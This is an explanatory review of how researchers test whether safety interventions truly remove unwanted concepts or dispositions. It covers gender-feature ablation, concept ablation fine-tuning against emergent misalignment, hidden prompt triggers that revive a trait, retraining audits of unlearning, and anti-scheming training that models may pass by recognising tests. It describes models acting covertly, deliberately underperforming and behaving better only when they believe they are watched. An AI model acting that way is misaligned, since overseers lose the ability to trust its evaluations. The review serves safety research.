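Testing whether an intervention removed a concept is easier when researchers know which cue might replace it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that detected only gender would have labelled every training example correctly. The researchers inspected 67 sparse-autoencoder features that contributed to the classifier's answers, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. They did this without labelled examples that separated gender from profession.

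They tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If $p$ is the share of answers that match the person's profession and $g$ is the share that match the person's gender, then

$$a = p + g - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad b = p - g + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on the groups from training (male professors and female nurses) and $b$ is the accuracy on the two new groups. The last two columns use these formulas.

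| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on training groups | Accuracy on new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier was almost perfect on the groups it was trained on and wrong about three quarters of the time on new groups. Switching off the features removed most of this difference. The retraining result is particularly good evidence because it used the original biased training set, in which gender still predicted every answer. The classifier could have learned to detect gender from other features, but its accuracy on the new groups rose instead.

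The balanced set separates profession only from gender. If the professors' biographies were also longer than the nurses', for example, a classifier that relied on length could still pass. Apart from the gender balance, the test biographies were like the training ones and covered the same two professions, so the result supports a narrow claim about gender in this task.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

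Concept ablation fine-tuning applies a similar idea to language models. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to control what a model learns from data that teaches something unwanted along with something useful. They find directions in the hidden states that represent the unwanted concept and remove them throughout fine-tuning, so that training cannot easily build on them. They hope the model will learn the task without the concept and behave accordingly on new kinds of prompt.

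A common test is whether the method prevents emergent misalignment, here meaning that a model trained to give bad advice on a narrow topic also gives it on unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a closely related experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Nadaf derived a small set of directions from the differences between the hidden states and fixed them before any harmful training.

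After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to broad questions were misaligned. Removing the directions during fine-tuning cut this to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model with no harmful training raised misalignment from 0% to as much as 45.4%.

These results are good evidence that the directions matter, but not that the intervention separated the narrow lesson from the broad disposition. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that both measures use the same ratings of alignment, so anything that raised those ratings generally would lower both. The model may have learned the narrow lesson without it spreading, or it may not have learned it at all.

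Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inoculation Adapters* that even setting the learning rate to zero would prevent emergent misalignment. They therefore trained models on data that taught two traits at once, both of which should spread to new prompts. One dataset contained reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. After a successful intervention, the model should answer unrelated questions in French and without misalignment. Across nine such setups, concept ablation gave a worse average trade-off between the wanted and unwanted traits than the best alternatives, though the uncertainty was large. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes removing the link between the concept and the task during training, so that the concept remains available to the model.

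The method of suppression also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from a misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering. Removing a direction adds no comparable push for training to compensate for.

### Looking for the trigger that brings a trait back

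A model can pass on hundreds of unrelated questions and still misbehave when the prompt contains a particular cue. Riché and colleagues looked for such cues in models trained with inoculation prompts that requested the unwanted trait. They tested the trained models with six types of system prompt:

- none at all
- an irrelevant one, such as a description of an astronomer
- one with the same sentence structure as the training request but different content
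- one that negated the request, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant"
- one that used words like "evil" harmlessly
- one about the subject of the training data

The last four prompts brought back the unwanted trait to varying degrees, although none included a request for it. Training had made the trait depend on prompt features that the usual test prompt lacked.

Riché and colleagues' alternative is to attach a small set of extra weights that already produces the trait, train the model with those weights in place, and then detach them. They found no new triggers from the basic version of this method in the three setups they checked. An automated auditor then searched for harmful prompts in 20 conversations with each model, and they tried the most effective prompts from all the models on every model. These prompts did not significantly increase misalignment in the models trained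 with the extra weights, compared with the model before training. They call this weak evidence, because a search can miss triggers.

Nadaf used a different check on a weight edit meant to remove misalignment from a trained model, adding the misaligned directions back to the hidden states in increasing amounts. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing the behaviour back should take a larger amount than in the unedited model. It took the same amount, and about 97% of the corresponding internal structure was again inside the space that the edit had cleared, so the edit had left the disposition in place.

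### Retraining on some forgotten facts to look for others

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as information that could help someone build a weapon. Most tests count how many questions the model answers correctly. This measures whether the model gives the information, but not whether its weights still contain it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the answer had been different. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year was correct. With $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, $U$ for the unlearning method and $Y$ for the answer, the condition is

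$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an audit. They choose facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining cannot have taught the model the remaining facts, so if it answers questions about them correctly, the information must still have been in the weights. The audit also changes the format from plain statements in unlearning to multiple-choice questions in retraining and testing.

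Their measure compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the remaining facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the remaining facts}}$$

For knowledge from the model's original training, recovery was at least 88% for every method tested, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. If the original model got 80% right on questions with four options, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 31%. The measured recovery was far higher, so most of the information was hidden rather than gone.

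The audit's weak point is its assumption that the facts are independent. If some facts help a model work out others, retraining could teach the model what the audit is meant to uncover. Deeb and Roger therefore also used random birth years for invented people, which a model could not predict by reasoning. The model first had to learn these years through fine-tuning, and unlearning looked more robust on them than on knowledge from original training. Tests on recently implanted beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method removes beliefs learned in original training.

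An audit can show that a model still holds information, but failing to recover the information does not show that it is gone, because a better recovery method might succeed. A falling probability of giving the answer is even weaker evidence of removal. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which proposes a method meant to withstand such audits, notes a case where the probability of the harmful answer kept falling although the unlearning was not robust. Holmov and colleagues used a mask to show that original answers can likewise survive factual edits.

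### Training a model not to act covertly

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained reasoning models to consult written principles before acting. These principles forbid covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers then tested the models in environments unlike those used in training. The training made covert actions much less common even in these environments, but did not eliminate them.

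However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that recognising a test made covert actions less likely and failing to recognise one made them more likely. New environments can't remove this problem, because they are also tests.

A short calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let $q$ be the share of episodes in which the model recognises a test, $c_T$ its rate of covert actions in those episodes, and $c_D$ its rate in the others. The rate that researchers observe is

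$$c = q\,c_T + (1-q)\,c_D$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that $c_T$ is 2% and $c_D$ is 15%. If the model recognises 20% of the tests before training, the observed rate is 12.4%. If training only makes it better at recognising tests, so that $q$ rises to 90%, the observed rate falls to 3.3%. Covert behaviour would appear to drop by almost three quarters, but the model would be as likely as before to act covertly when it believed nobody was testing it.

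Researchers could look separately at episodes in which the model does not mention a test. If covert actions become less common in those episodes too, the training has probably done more than improve the model's recognition of tests. But models often recognise tests without mentioning them, so the model may have recognised the test in some of those episodes. For example, in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a judge found stated awareness of testing in 6% to 23% of episodes for the base model and a control, but in only 0% to 1% for the model trained to show oversight-dependent behaviour. The researchers also asked the models directly whether a transcript came from a test, so that they did not rely only on what the models wrote unprompted. A direct question can suggest the idea of a test to a model that had not considered it, though.

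Researchers could also make test environments harder to distinguish from real use. The gap between 7.6% and 0.3% in Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much more realistic simulated conversations need to become, although the real sessions were about coding and had much lower stakes. Using a steering vector to reduce the model's awareness that it is being tested could also help, but only after researchers have shown that the vector does not directly change the model's caution.

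### How far each test went from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a way to measure, before any training, how far a new prompt is from the training data. The researchers average the base model's hidden states over the training prompts, then measure how similar the new prompt's hidden state is to that average. In all twelve settings they tried, prompts further from the training data produced less misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. A test that uses only distant questions may therefore find little misalignment even without a safety intervention, so researchers need to run the unprotected model on the same questions. The effects of training that improves behaviour might also fade with distance, although these experiments did not test that.

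The table lists the main examples roughly in order of how far each test is from the data used for the intervention, starting with the closest.

| Intervention | What was new in the test | What stayed the same | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Question format, and retraining on other facts | The forgotten facts | Retraining helped the model guess |
| Removing gender features | Female professors and male nurses | Professions and type of text | The classifier uses another cue |
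| Steering awareness in a model trained to write type hints | A coding habit learned after the researchers built the vector | A known signal of testing | The vector changes coding style |
| Removing persona directions during training | Questions on unrelated subjects | Ordinary prompts without a trigger | The model never learned the narrow lesson |
| Training against covert behaviour | Different environments and tasks | Every environment was a test | The model recognises tests more often |

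The order is approximate, since no single scale covers a change of format, a new coding habit and a new environment. Tests further from the original setting also did not always give stronger evidence. The unlearning audit stayed closest to the original material and gave one of the clearest results, because retraining should affect a model's answers differently if knowledge was hidden than if it was removed. The covert-behaviour study went much further from its training environments, but a model could have passed either by becoming more honest or by getting better at spotting tests.
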